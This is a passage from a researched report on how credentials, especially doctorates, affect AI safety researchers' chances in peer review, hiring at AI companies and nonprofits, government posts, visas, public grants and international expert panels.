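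Reviewers can also push authors towards the wrong work. The student complained that forum readers had ignored his reviewed paper proving that a certain kind of AI agent would not aim to kill everyone. A commenter who liked his research replied that the proof relied on assumptions that made it much less relevant to real systems, and that academic authors often make such assumptions to get a tractable result. The student disputed part of this description, and said his complaint was that nobody seemed to be investigating whether such problems could be overcome. Another commenter pointed out that the paper at least stated its assumptions, while most work leaves similarly strong ones unstated. Both commenters can be right, and a reader who knows only that the paper passed review can't see the trade-off between relevance and tractability.

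Work that skips peer review may still face other controls. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff closely checked research papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Forums don't impose this kind of screening, but they also have no reviewers who can delay a paper.

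The choice is easier for researchers who can post their work immediately and also submit it. They lose little time, and others in the field can use the result while the conference decides. They give up anonymity, but evidence from ICLR suggests that anonymity helps an unknown author less than she might hope. An acceptance helps her more than it would a professor, because it gives officials and employers who can't judge the paper a reason to take it seriously. A rejection with specific objections can also be useful, since she may have nobody else to tell her that her paper overlooks the most similar earlier work.

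## How laboratories, nonprofits and universities hire

An employer can learn far more about a researcher than a conference reviewer can, by setting her tests, interviewing her and calling people who have worked with her. The employer also risks more, since a bad hire takes up a salary and a supervisor's time. AI companies, safety nonprofits and universities handle that risk differently, and a missing doctorate matters much more to some than to others.

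### What AI companies ask for

In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job notice for people who run experiments on powerful AI systems, Anthropic lists "formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates need not have. It also requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. These statements are consistent only if experience can fully replace the degree, which seems to be the intention. In newer wording for its full-time jobs, Anthropic accepts a combination of education, training and experience, and lets candidates show their field of study through professional work.

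The degree requirements in OpenAI's job notices vary by team. The company looks for a doctorate or equivalent research experience in its notice for *Researcher, Alignment*. A degree is only a bonus for *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post, but candidates need at least four years in a field such as security research and a strong record, which can consist of publications, open-source projects or internal work. OpenAI mentions no degree in its notice for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, which is open to people who have never worked on safety. It also mentions none for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, where it wants a record of solving hard technical problems, for example in mathematics contests. But a job-listing site's copy of the *Researcher* notice for robustness and safety training lists a degree as a requirement, with no alternative.

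Google publishes the job notices for Google DeepMind. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years of software or machine-learning work and experience with research teams. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires only two years of engineering, but also experience in a frontier AI research environment and with the risks of the most advanced models. An outsider may find that experience harder to get than a doctorate, because few organisations can provide it. For the more senior role in *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), Google wants six years of experience and at least one scientific publication.

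| Job | Wording on education | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience" | $350,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment | "a PhD or equivalent experience in research" | $295,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | PhD, master's or equivalent experience "nice to have but not required" | $295,000–445,000 |
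| OpenAI, agent safety | None | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment science | None | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, robustness and safety training | "Ph.D. or other degree" | $380,000–500,000 |
| Google, research engineer | Bachelor's degree "or equivalent practical experience" | $174,000–253,000 |
| Google, research scientist | Bachelor's degree "or equivalent practical experience" | $174,000–253,000 |
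| Google, senior staff scientist | "PhD in Computer Science, a related field, or equivalent practical experience" | $262,000–365,000 |

A job that lists a doctorate doesn't always pay more. OpenAI's agent safety job has a higher minimum salary than its alignment job, which lists a doctorate or its equivalent. Most of these notices accept experience in place of education, but the companies rarely define what counts as equivalent. Whoever screens the applications decides, and candidates can't check the decision.

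Anthropic explains more of its hiring process than most employers. On its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV. Technical candidates then write code live in a shared online tool and may look things up. These interviews give a self-taught programmer a fair chance to show what she can do. If she fails, she gets no feedback and normally has to wait a year to reapply.

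### Research scientists and research engineers

Machine-learning companies have traditionally divided research between two jobs. Research scientists, most of whom had doctorates, chose the questions and designed the experiments. Research engineers, many of whom had no doctorate, wrote the code and ran the models. A person without a doctorate could join as an engineer but then find it hard to lead a project.

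Some years ago, staff from several laboratories argued online about how much this division held people back. An Anthropic employee wrote that his company was short of good engineers, and that anyone who could contribute substantially to a major machine-learning library could get an interview at a safety laboratory. DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials. One of its researchers answered that it would happily hire self-taught engineers, though probably not as research scientists. Others replied that DeepMind's engineers had more trouble leading projects than OpenAI's, and one knew of a person without a doctorate who had left Google partly for that reason and later led a team elsewhere.

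The DeepMind researcher pointed out that two engineers in safety were leading research projects at the time. He expected most project leaders at every laboratory to have doctorates, even with hiring purely on merit, because he thought people with doctorates were usually better at leading research. Neither side had more than a few cases. One critic conceded that weaker research ability could explain their bad experiences at DeepMind as well as the lack of a doctorate could. Comparing promotions among scientists and engineers with similar records would help settle the question, but no laboratory seems to have published such a comparison.

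The formal division has since weakened. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team said that it did not expect engineers to have a doctorate, and that scientists did not need one if they showed comparable research skill. By summer 2026, Google was advertising a scientist job and an engineer job in DeepMind safety with the same education requirement and the same pay. The engineer's duties included researching new alignment methods, while the scientist's were mostly to build and test controls on AI agents, so the titles are a poor guide to who does the research. OpenAI advertises both roles in a single notice for its alignment jobs. Anthropic says that engineers are authors on all its papers, often as first author. On an earlier hiring page, *Join the team making AI safe* (2025), it said that both groups shared the title "Member of Technical Staff".

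These changes help engineers far more than other people without doctorates. Anthropic still interviews engineers and researchers differently, and advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will perform better. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews that MATS conducted in 2024 and reports that virtually every job at the large AI companies requires very strong software development skills. Merging the engineer and researcher titles therefore does little for someone who taught herself decision theory but codes poorly.

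Engineering may also become a harder way into the field. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. Senior engineers already benefit much more from these systems because they notice badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it and end up with programs that somebody has to rewrite. Companies also tend to choose their existing engineers for jobs applying safety research to their products. Experience matters more than a degree for those jobs, but candidates can get most of that experience only by working at these companies.

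### Why safety organisations rely on references

Like the companies, safety nonprofits seldom insist on a doctorate. They are usually much smaller, and MATS Research traced their caution in hiring to a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, and an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its existing staff. Many therefore hire only candidates who can work with little supervision from the first day, even when they have money for more staff. Because a hiring mistake could do them serious harm, they prefer candidates whom they or a trusted colleague have already seen at work. Some larger organisations had the supervisors but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount.

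Fellowships such as MATS matter to employers for the same reason. Ordinary academic references help much less, and one interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

A reference is more useful to an employer when the person giving it praises applicants selectively and accurately. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants could work without close supervision. If a professor praises all 100, each still has a 10% chance of being suitable. If a mentor gives her top rating to 11 of them, including 6 of the suitable 10, an applicant with that rating has about a 55% chance. The employer can use this figure only if it knows how sparingly the mentor praises people, so a reference from an equally careful stranger would be less useful.

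MATS Research described its account as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in the result, because its fellowship supplies the kind of reference that employers said they wanted. A reader who asked how well the similar 2024 report had held up was told that nobody had expressly checked. These limits don't cast doubt on the finding as a description of what managers believe, and the managers' explanation is plausible. But managers may also overrate people they know, and interviewing them can't reveal that.

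References matter most for people whose main talent is coming up with new ideas. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues report, small organisations had little demand for such people, because most had formed around one founder's vision. One interviewee complained that there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Most interviewees thought the reliable way to identify the good ones was to have several experts talk with them, usually over some weeks. People who run experiments quickly are easier to judge, since an employer can compare their papers, code and times on a programming test. By late 2025, a majority of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, though outsiders find this ability the hardest to demonstrate.

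Respondents to a separate 80,000 Hours survey, summarised in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), put more weight on work that strangers can see. The 38 respondents, who run organisations in the field, strongly urged applicants to publish their projects, essays and comments to show employers that they do good work and are reasonable people. They also recommended going to events and meeting people, especially in Washington. Several thought that an introductory course or a fellowship, added to talent or one to three years of relevant experience, could be enough to get hired, but they excluded technical research jobs from this advice.

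Barnes's summary doesn't mention degrees. Employers had most trouble finding organisational skill, policy experience, fluent Mandarin, and European citizenship combined with knowledge of AI. Barnes doesn't report how many people gave each answer, so we can't tell from the survey how often a doctorate came up. The two studies are consistent if public work gets an unknown applicant noticed and a reference then decides between the finalists.

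### University posts

Universities normally require a doctorate for a lectureship or professorship, and postdoctoral posts require one by definition. Some universities appoint experienced practitioners without doctorates to teaching posts, but these rarely come with a research group. A researcher with many well-known papers but only a bachelor's degree could apply to Anthropic or OpenAI as any other candidate would, but would usually have to persuade a university to make an exception.

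Universities have other research jobs with lower requirements. Research engineers and research assistants usually need a bachelor's or master's degree, and the professor whose grant pays them often has the most influence over who is hired. Departments can also appoint visitors and affiliates, generally at their own discretion and often without pay. They can usually appoint someone without a doctorate, as long as a member of staff wants to work with that person.

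Internships can be even more open. The DeepMind researcher from the online argument had once screened applicants for an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. One applicant's blog post was easily enough to earn an interview and nearly enough to earn an offer. The centre specialises in AI safety, so its staff could judge the post themselves. Most computer science departments have fewer people who could do so.

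The academics MATS interviewed in 2024 mostly wanted people who run experiments well, but they valued original thinkers more than the companies did. They particularly valued work that connects current language models to older concepts in AI, while companies and most small safety organisations study current models for their own sake. Someone who learned the field from forum posts is likely to know the older literature less well than recent work, so a university may doubt her even for a post that doesn't require a doctorate.

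### What employers say and whom they hire

The wording of a job notice is weak evidence of whom a company hires. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a report from the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, compared job notices with hiring at companies that had stopped requiring a college degree for some jobs. It covers the general labour market, not AI safety. According to Kinni's summary (*This Week in Leadership*, March 25, 2024), the number of roles for which employers dropped the requirement increased fourfold between 2014 and 2023, but in a sample of 11,300 of those roles, the share of workers hired without a degree grew by only about 3.5%.

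About 45% of the companies that announced they were dropping degree requirements did not meaningfully change their hiring, according to Higher Ed Dive. Academica's *Skill-based hiring lags behind policy changes* adds that 18% hired more people without degrees for a while, but the share of such hires then fell below its original level. The remaining third or so accounted for almost all the change. Some hiring managers presumably kept choosing the same kind of people after their companies dropped the requirement.

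The comparison with AI companies is loose, because the study covered college degrees, not doctorates. The AI companies are also younger and may never have had a strict degree requirement to drop. One figure published by Anthropic allows a rough check. About half of its technical staff have a doctorate, so it does hire many people without one. The company also says that "plenty" of its staff never went to college, but gives no number.

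Despite that figure, a doctorate could still improve an applicant's chances, because nobody outside the company knows how many of its applicants have one. If the share were 28%, as it was among applicants to MATS's cohort 9.0, then 28 applicants with doctorates would get as many jobs as 72 without, and each would be about 2.6 times as likely to be hired. If half of Anthropic's applicants had doctorates, the chances would be equal. Any advantage could come from better research skills rather than a preference for the credential. The figure also covers all technical staff, most of whom may not work on safety.

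### People without contacts

When employers hire on references, a former MATS fellow with a bachelor's degree can be chosen over a candidate with a doctorate whom nobody in the field knows. Lacking a doctorate hurts a candidate more if she also has no referee, because she has neither kind of evidence. Hiring on references replaces the need for a degree with the need to know people in the field, which is harder to see because companies don't list it in job notices.

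The DeepMind researcher said openly that the laboratory received more applications than it could interview for, and that his own recommendation would have been enough to get someone an interview. After that, he expected the result to depend mainly on skill. A reference at that stage is little trouble for the employer and can save a good applicant from a hurried reading of her CV. It also means that two people with the same skills can have very different chances of showing them.

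Employers depend on references because senior researchers are scarce, and that scarcity also limits how many references exist. In its 2025 post, Google DeepMind's safety team reported that around 10 of its members did substantial mentoring outside the company. Over the previous year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. This is a generous effort for a team that said people were by far its biggest bottleneck, but it reaches only a small fraction of the people who apply to MATS alone.

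Employers suggested that MATS Research have mentors grade every fellow on the same scale for independence, speed, communication and judgement about what to research, so that employers could compare fellows whose mentors they had never met. This would help only people who had already won a fellowship. Some organisations instead wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship but would leave out most of the research. Others complained that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A four-week trial would therefore miss some of what employers most want to know, but it would let a candidate without a referee show her work directly if she could take the time off from her job.

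## Government jobs, visas and public grants

Public bodies often can't decide for themselves what counts as equivalent to a degree, as companies can, because a law or a government-wide standard sets the minimum. Where the law doesn't cover the question, officials use their own judgement.

### Jobs at three AI bodies

The EU AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models for the European Commission. It has recruited many of its technical specialists as contract agents, who work on limited contracts rather than as permanent officials. EU employment law sorts contract agents into four function groups. Group IV, for advisory and comparable technical work, requires at least three years of completed university studies and a diploma. The only alternative is professional training of an equivalent level, which the recruiter may accept where the interests of the service justify it. The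 clause doesn't mention experience, so it would be hard to qualify through years of reading and unsupervised research.

Group III covers drafting, accounting and similar technical tasks. Applicants can qualify with a school diploma that gives access to higher education and three years of relevant experience. A self-taught EU citizen could therefore get a technical support job at the AI Office, but would normally need a bachelor's degree to become a specialist there. Neither group requires a doctorate.

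The United States tests advanced models at a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Federal law generally forbids agencies to set a minimum education for jobs they fill by open competition, except for scientific, technical and professional posts whose duties nobody could perform without that education. The government's personnel office has applied this exception to computer scientists, who need a bachelor's degree in computer science, or another bachelor's degree with at least 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. Experience cannot substitute for this education.

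The standards for related job titles are looser. A data scientist can combine college courses with experience, which suits someone who left university before graduating. An information technology specialist can qualify on experience alone. So NIST could hire the same self-taught programmer under one title but not another, even if the daily work were much the same. Agencies also make some appointments outside the ordinary competition, with more freedom to set their own requirements. A manager who wanted a particular researcher without a degree would probably have to use one of these appointments.

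In Britain, the AI Security Institute is part of a government department, which must by law choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. No statute requires the institute's researchers to have a degree. The institute can set its own requirements in job notices, and asking for experience of leading research may exclude beginners as effectively as asking for a degree. But it could lawfully give a research scientist post to a self-taught person with a strong record, which would be difficult at the AI Office and mostly impossible under the American standard for computer scientists. Some posts require security clearance, which can depend on how long the applicant has lived in the country.

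A person who left a doctorate with a master's degree meets all of these legal minimums. The rules exclude people without a bachelor's degree, who are a much smaller group. They also restrict foreigners, because ordinary federal jobs go to American citizens and EU jobs normally go to citizens of member states.

### Three visas

Someone who finds a job abroad usually needs a visa, and immigration officials apply their own tests. The American H-1B is for "specialty occupations", jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a directly related subject. The worker must hold such a degree or have equivalent experience. Officials usually count three years of specialised work as one year of college, so a person who never went to college needs 12 years of such work to match a four-year degree, and someone who completed two years needs six.

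The regulations add two conditions that are hard for independent researchers to meet. The applicant must have gained the experience alongside colleagues who hold a degree or its equivalent in the specialty, so years spent alone on a grant may not count. She also needs recognition of her expertise, for instance from two authorities in the field. An employer that advertises a job without any degree requirement, as OpenAI did for its agent safety role, may find it harder to show that the job is a specialty occupation. A presidential proclamation of September 2025, initially in force for a year, also required a $100,000 payment with many new petitions for workers outside the country, which few small nonprofits could afford.

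The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics, does not require a degree. An applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria. Officials then consider all the evidence together and decide whether she is among the small percentage at the very top of the field. An American employer or agent has to file the petition, so an independent researcher can't file her own.

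Applicants for Britain's Global Talent visa normally first need an endorsement from a body that knows their field. Researchers who apply through scientific peer review need a doctorate or equivalent research experience, which may come from industry, and a recommendation from an eminent person in Britain who knows their work. They also need other evidence, such as a prestigious fellowship or prize. The digital technology route doesn't require a degree. Applicants need three letters from established figures, evidence that they are leaders or could become leaders, and two of four other kinds of evidence, which include published research. Unlike the H-1B, the visa doesn't tie its holder to one employer.

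### What three conference papers are worth

Suppose a researcher has no college education, has worked on alignment for four years on private grants, and has three papers at large machine-learning conferences. She is eight years short of the work experience she needs for an H-1B, even if officials count all her work. Her papers would help show recognition but wouldn't reduce the experience required.

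The O-1A is more promising. The eight criteria apply to her roughly as follows.

| O-1A criterion | What the three papers supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised prizes for excellence | Nothing, since acceptance is not a prize | A best-paper award or similar honour |
| Membership that requires outstanding achievement | Nothing | Admission by expert judges; a society that anyone can join doesn't count |
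| Published material about her | Nothing | An article about her and her work in a professional publication or major media |
| Judging the work of others | Nothing directly | Completed reviews for a conference or journal |
| Original contributions of major significance | Evidence of originality | Evidence of influence, such as citations, use by laboratories and detailed expert letters |
| Scholarly articles | Probably enough | Little |
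| Critical role at a distinguished organisation | Nothing if she works alone | A post at such an organisation and a letter explaining her part in its work |
| High pay for the field | Nothing | A salary well above that of her peers |

She therefore meets one criterion and needs two more. Reviewing is the easiest to add, because large machine-learning conferences need thousands of reviewers and often recruit them from their authors. An invitation to review isn't enough, so she should keep proof that she finished the work. For the third, she could document the influence of her papers or join a well-known safety organisation in a role that it can honestly describe as critical. Posts on LessWrong would add little to the scholarly articles criterion, which covers professional journals and other major media, though an expert could mention them in a letter.

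Even then, an official could refuse her, because three papers and some reviewing are ordinary for a final-year doctoral student, and the last test is whether she is at the top of her field. Her case would be much stronger if one of the papers had introduced a method that several laboratories use.

In Britain she could claim equivalent research experience, but officials would be comparing four years of unsupervised work with a doctorate of about the same length. She would still need the eminent recommender and the further evidence. The technology route fits her better. Her papers count as the published research, and a widely used open-source tool for testing models might count as a second kind of evidence. She would then need recommendations from three established people, so her chances depend partly on whom she knows, as they do with employers.

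### Who may apply for public money

Private funders can pay an individual directly, but public research funders mostly pay organisations, which is usually a bigger obstacle for an independent researcher than not having a doctorate.

| Funder | Doctorate | Host organisation |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council, Starting and Consolidator Grants | Required | Required, in an EU or associated country |
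| European Research Council, Advanced Grants | Not required, but applicants need a strong ten-year record | Required, in an EU or associated country |
| UK Research and Innovation, main research council grants | Usually a doctorate or equivalent experience | Required, from among eligible organisations |
| US National Science Foundation, ordinary research grants | No general requirement | Required |
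| US National Science Foundation, CAREER awards | Required | Required, usually with a tenure-track post |
| ARIA, open funding calls | Not required | Not required |

The European Research Council uses the date of a scientist's doctorate to decide which early-career grant they may apply for, so an applicant without a doctorate has no date to count from. She could in principle apply for an Advanced Grant, but she would be competing with senior professors on achievements over the past ten years, and a university or institute would have to agree to host her.

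The National Science Foundation makes its ordinary awards to universities, nonprofits and similar bodies, which choose the person who will lead the project. A self-taught researcher at an eligible nonprofit could therefore lead one, but someone working alone could not, even with a doctorate in physics. Although no formal rule requires a doctorate, reviewers consider whether the team is qualified, so a self-taught researcher doesn't compete on equal terms with a professor. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees Britain's research councils, also works through eligible organisations, and many of its schemes accept equivalent research experience in place of a doctorate.

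Britain also has two newer sources of money closer to AI safety. One is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with partners including companies and charities. It offered grants of up to £1 million for alignment research. A grant that large normally requires an organisation that can sign a contract, employ people and account for the spending, so a lone researcher would do well to find one before applying, whatever degrees she has.

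The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs ambitious research, has invited applications from individuals as well as universities, companies and charities. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it funded a project on the supply of medicines led by the chief executive and the technology chief of the start-up HASH. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects on whether AI can help prove that software is secure. Formal proofs suit unknown applicants because a program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

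### What Congress objected to

Being eligible for a grant only ensures that an application is read. In December 2023, six members of the US House science committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about research money for the new AI Safety Institute. The six included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023). They complained that findings in the AI safety community were often self-referential and had not been improved by revision in response to expert criticism, and they wanted NIST to hold recipients of its money to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

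The committee's letter also criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for failing to announce a competition for its planned grants, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, which drew on reporting by Politico. The concern centred on a possible grant to RAND, a long-established think tank with links to effective altruism.

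The complaint about quality concerned a body of work, not the education of the people who produced it. It applies to a professor who cites only her friends, while a self-taught author can answer it well with a paper that has survived hostile reviewers. It still hurts people outside universities more, because so much of their work has appeared only on forums.

### The objection to Paul Christiano

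Three months after the letter, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. A complaint about his credentials would have been odd. The Commerce Department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*, listed a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and a mathematics degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had also run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he did pioneering work on training models from human feedback, and had started the initiative that became METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

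According to VentureBeat, NIST staff feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Their concern resembles the test of interests and biases that Goldman recommended to novices, except that the people applying it were scientists. One source also said that he had been rushed through hiring without anyone knowing, and the appointment reportedly came directly from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Transformer later pointed out a more concrete connection that the staff in VentureBeat's account did not raise: Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

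There may also have been a disagreement about method. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research", and that testing models for hypothetical risks was uncharted territory. He understood why its scientists were apprehensive. But he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and defended the speed of the hire because the president's order had set tight deadlines. A computer science doctorate doesn't cover those dangers, so Kaushik was presumably praising Christiano's experience of testing models.

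The evidence for the revolt is thin. VentureBeat had at least two anonymous sources, and Ars Technica found no public statement from any NIST employee who was considering leaving. The department doesn't comment on staffing, so it is unclear whether anyone resigned. Christiano got the job, and Transformer was still describing him as the centre's head of safety after it became CAISI. If the account is right, his doctorate and distinguished record did not protect him from suspicion about his community. A candidate without a doctorate would have faced the same suspicion, and perhaps doubts about their qualifications too.

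### Who leads the American centre

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was briefly the choice to direct CAISI in April 2026, but apparently lost the appointment because of his association with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account from sources familiar with the matter, in which the Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities. Neither account gives his education as a reason.

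His replacement, Chris Fall, had a conventional government career. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall left in July after three months, and an official said that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then became acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University before joining NIST (NIST, 2026).

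Raman was still the centre's temporary leader that November, when Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

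Technical credentials seem to matter even less in political posts. The Associated Press noted that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who were President Trump's AI czar and senior AI policy adviser until earlier in 2026, gained their expertise from technology investing, not from evaluating models. A president can give such appointees more influence over AI policy than any scientist at NIST has. But these posts depend on political trust, so a self-taught researcher can't plan a career around getting one.

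### David Dalrymple at ARIA

According to his online CV, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, became a programme director at ARIA, a public research funder, in 2023 and directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. He decided which research ARIA should fund, including work by academics with doctorates, although his CV lists only two "partial" doctorates of his own, in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in biophysics at Harvard.

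He had many other credentials. He earned bachelor's degrees in mathematics and computer science in 2005, and received a master's degree from MIT at 16, the youngest person ever to earn a graduate degree there. Google co-founder Larry Page and later the investor Peter Thiel funded his independent research. He co-invented the protocols behind the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and spent the two years before ARIA as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

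His appointment shows that a British public agency can put someone without a doctorate in charge of a large research budget. But he had three degrees, several academic publications and 15 years of technical work by then, so it doesn't show that people who taught themselves from forum posts can expect the same. He also came to AI safety late and, according to his CV, "caught up" on the subject at a summer fellowship run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015.

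ARIA has since announced that he chose to become a technical adviser to the programme. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it as technical specialist since before it began, replaced him as director. ARIA had already changed its plans because advanced AI had improved faster than projected and had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that companies might not make dangerous dual-use systems openly available. An agency that funds speculative research expects some of its hypotheses to fail, and ARIA reported this failure on the programme's page.

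## Expert panels, hearings and official advice

Governments also take advice from people they don't employ. An adviser usually doesn't control a budget, but officials who can't assess a technical claim may act on what she says. Three international projects now give governments scientific advice about advanced AI, and they choose their experts in different ways.

| Body | Who puts people forward | Education required | What is known of the members |
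|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (60 members) | Applicants themselves | Doctorate or equivalent experience | Most work in academia |
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | Applicants themselves, and governments | None | At least 38 have a doctorate or a university role |
| International AI Safety Report, advisory panel | Governments and international organisations | Left to whoever nominates | Includes professors and a government's chief science adviser |
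| International AI Safety Report, writers (33) | Not stated | None stated | 14 work outside universities, research institutes and public agencies |

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a panel of independent scientists to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Panel members can alert the office to a general-purpose model that they think poses risks across the Union, and they help it develop tests. Researchers applied individually and didn't need a government or university to nominate them.

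The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience", as well as professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. The Commission didn't define equivalent experience, but the demand for impact makes the degree less important. A self-taught researcher can use influential papers to show both equivalent experience and impact, while someone with a new doctorate and no influential work would not meet the impact requirement. Applicants could also attach a statement from a public authority in a member state vouching for their scientific expertise, which could help someone without a doctorate who has worked with a national AI institute.

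Other conditions probably excluded more safety researchers than the education rule did. People employed by or under contract to a provider of AI systems could not apply, which ruled out safety engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Independent researchers on private grants were eligible, but they had to declare any grant from an organisation with an interest in the field, because the Commission asked about employment, consultancy and research support over the previous five years. It publishes the declarations of the people it selects.

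The Commission also wanted at least four-fifths of the 60 members to be citizens of EU or other European Economic Area countries, with no more than three from any one of those countries. That left about 12 places for everyone else, including British and American researchers.

The European Commission announced the appointments in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It says most members work in academia and the others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center are members, so leading a safety organisation outside a university did not rule out appointment. The Commission's list gives names and nationalities but no degrees, so it doesn't show how many members relied on equivalent experience.

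### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations set no educational requirement for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* listed the criteria as outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Applicants submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages. Governments could also nominate people, and the UN promised those nominations "due consideration".

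More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and about 1.5% got a place. That is lower than the acceptance rate reported by any of the fellowships. The UN's digital technologies office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

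Although the criteria were open, 38 of the 40 biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* mention a doctorate, the title "Dr." or a university role. The other two belong to Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta who leads work on alignment, and Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance at the Russian bank Sberbank. At most two members therefore have neither a doctorate nor an academic post, and perhaps none do, since a two-sentence biography can easily leave out a degree.

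The strongest applicants may have had doctorates, or the reviewers, with up to 7,800 pages of CVs to read, may have used degrees and titles as a quick filter. The biographies aren't enough to tell which. The terms may also have discouraged independent researchers, because members serve three years without pay, which is easier on a professor's salary than on a short-term grant. The EU, by contrast, pays panel members for specific tasks it requests.

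The panel elected Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as one of its two co-chairs. Her biography lists a professorship at Columbia University but no doctorate.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a regular scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, chairs it. In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank an advisory panel whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Panel members comment on drafts but don't write them.

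Each government decides whom to nominate. In the British government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee was a professor at the University of São Paulo and Canada's was the country's chief science adviser. To be nominated, a self-taught researcher would have to be known to her own government.

The writers are a more mixed group. Of the 33 people who wrote under Bengio, 14 gave a university as their affiliation, four a research institute and one a public agency. Twelve worked at nonprofits, think tanks and similar organisations, such as Apollo Research and Epoch AI. Two, Stephen Clare and Girish Sastry, are listed as "Independent". Clare was one of the two lead writers, so someone without an institution can hold one of the most senior writing jobs on an official scientific report. Affiliations don't show how many of the writers lack a doctorate.

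The senior advisers, who review the draft, have much more conventional backgrounds. Bengio and colleagues list 20 of the 24 at universities or research institutes, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. This may be because writing takes months, and professors have little time for it, while an adviser's name also helps persuade governments that the report is sound.

The same people often serve on more than one of these bodies. At least 10 of the EU panel's 60 members had helped with the 2026 report, four as its chair, writers or senior advisers and six as informal reviewers. Bengio belongs to all three projects. Commenting on a draft may therefore be a realistic way for a newcomer to become known to officials. But the overlap doesn't prove this, because two bodies seeking experts on the same subject would choose many of the same people anyway.

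### Legislative hearings

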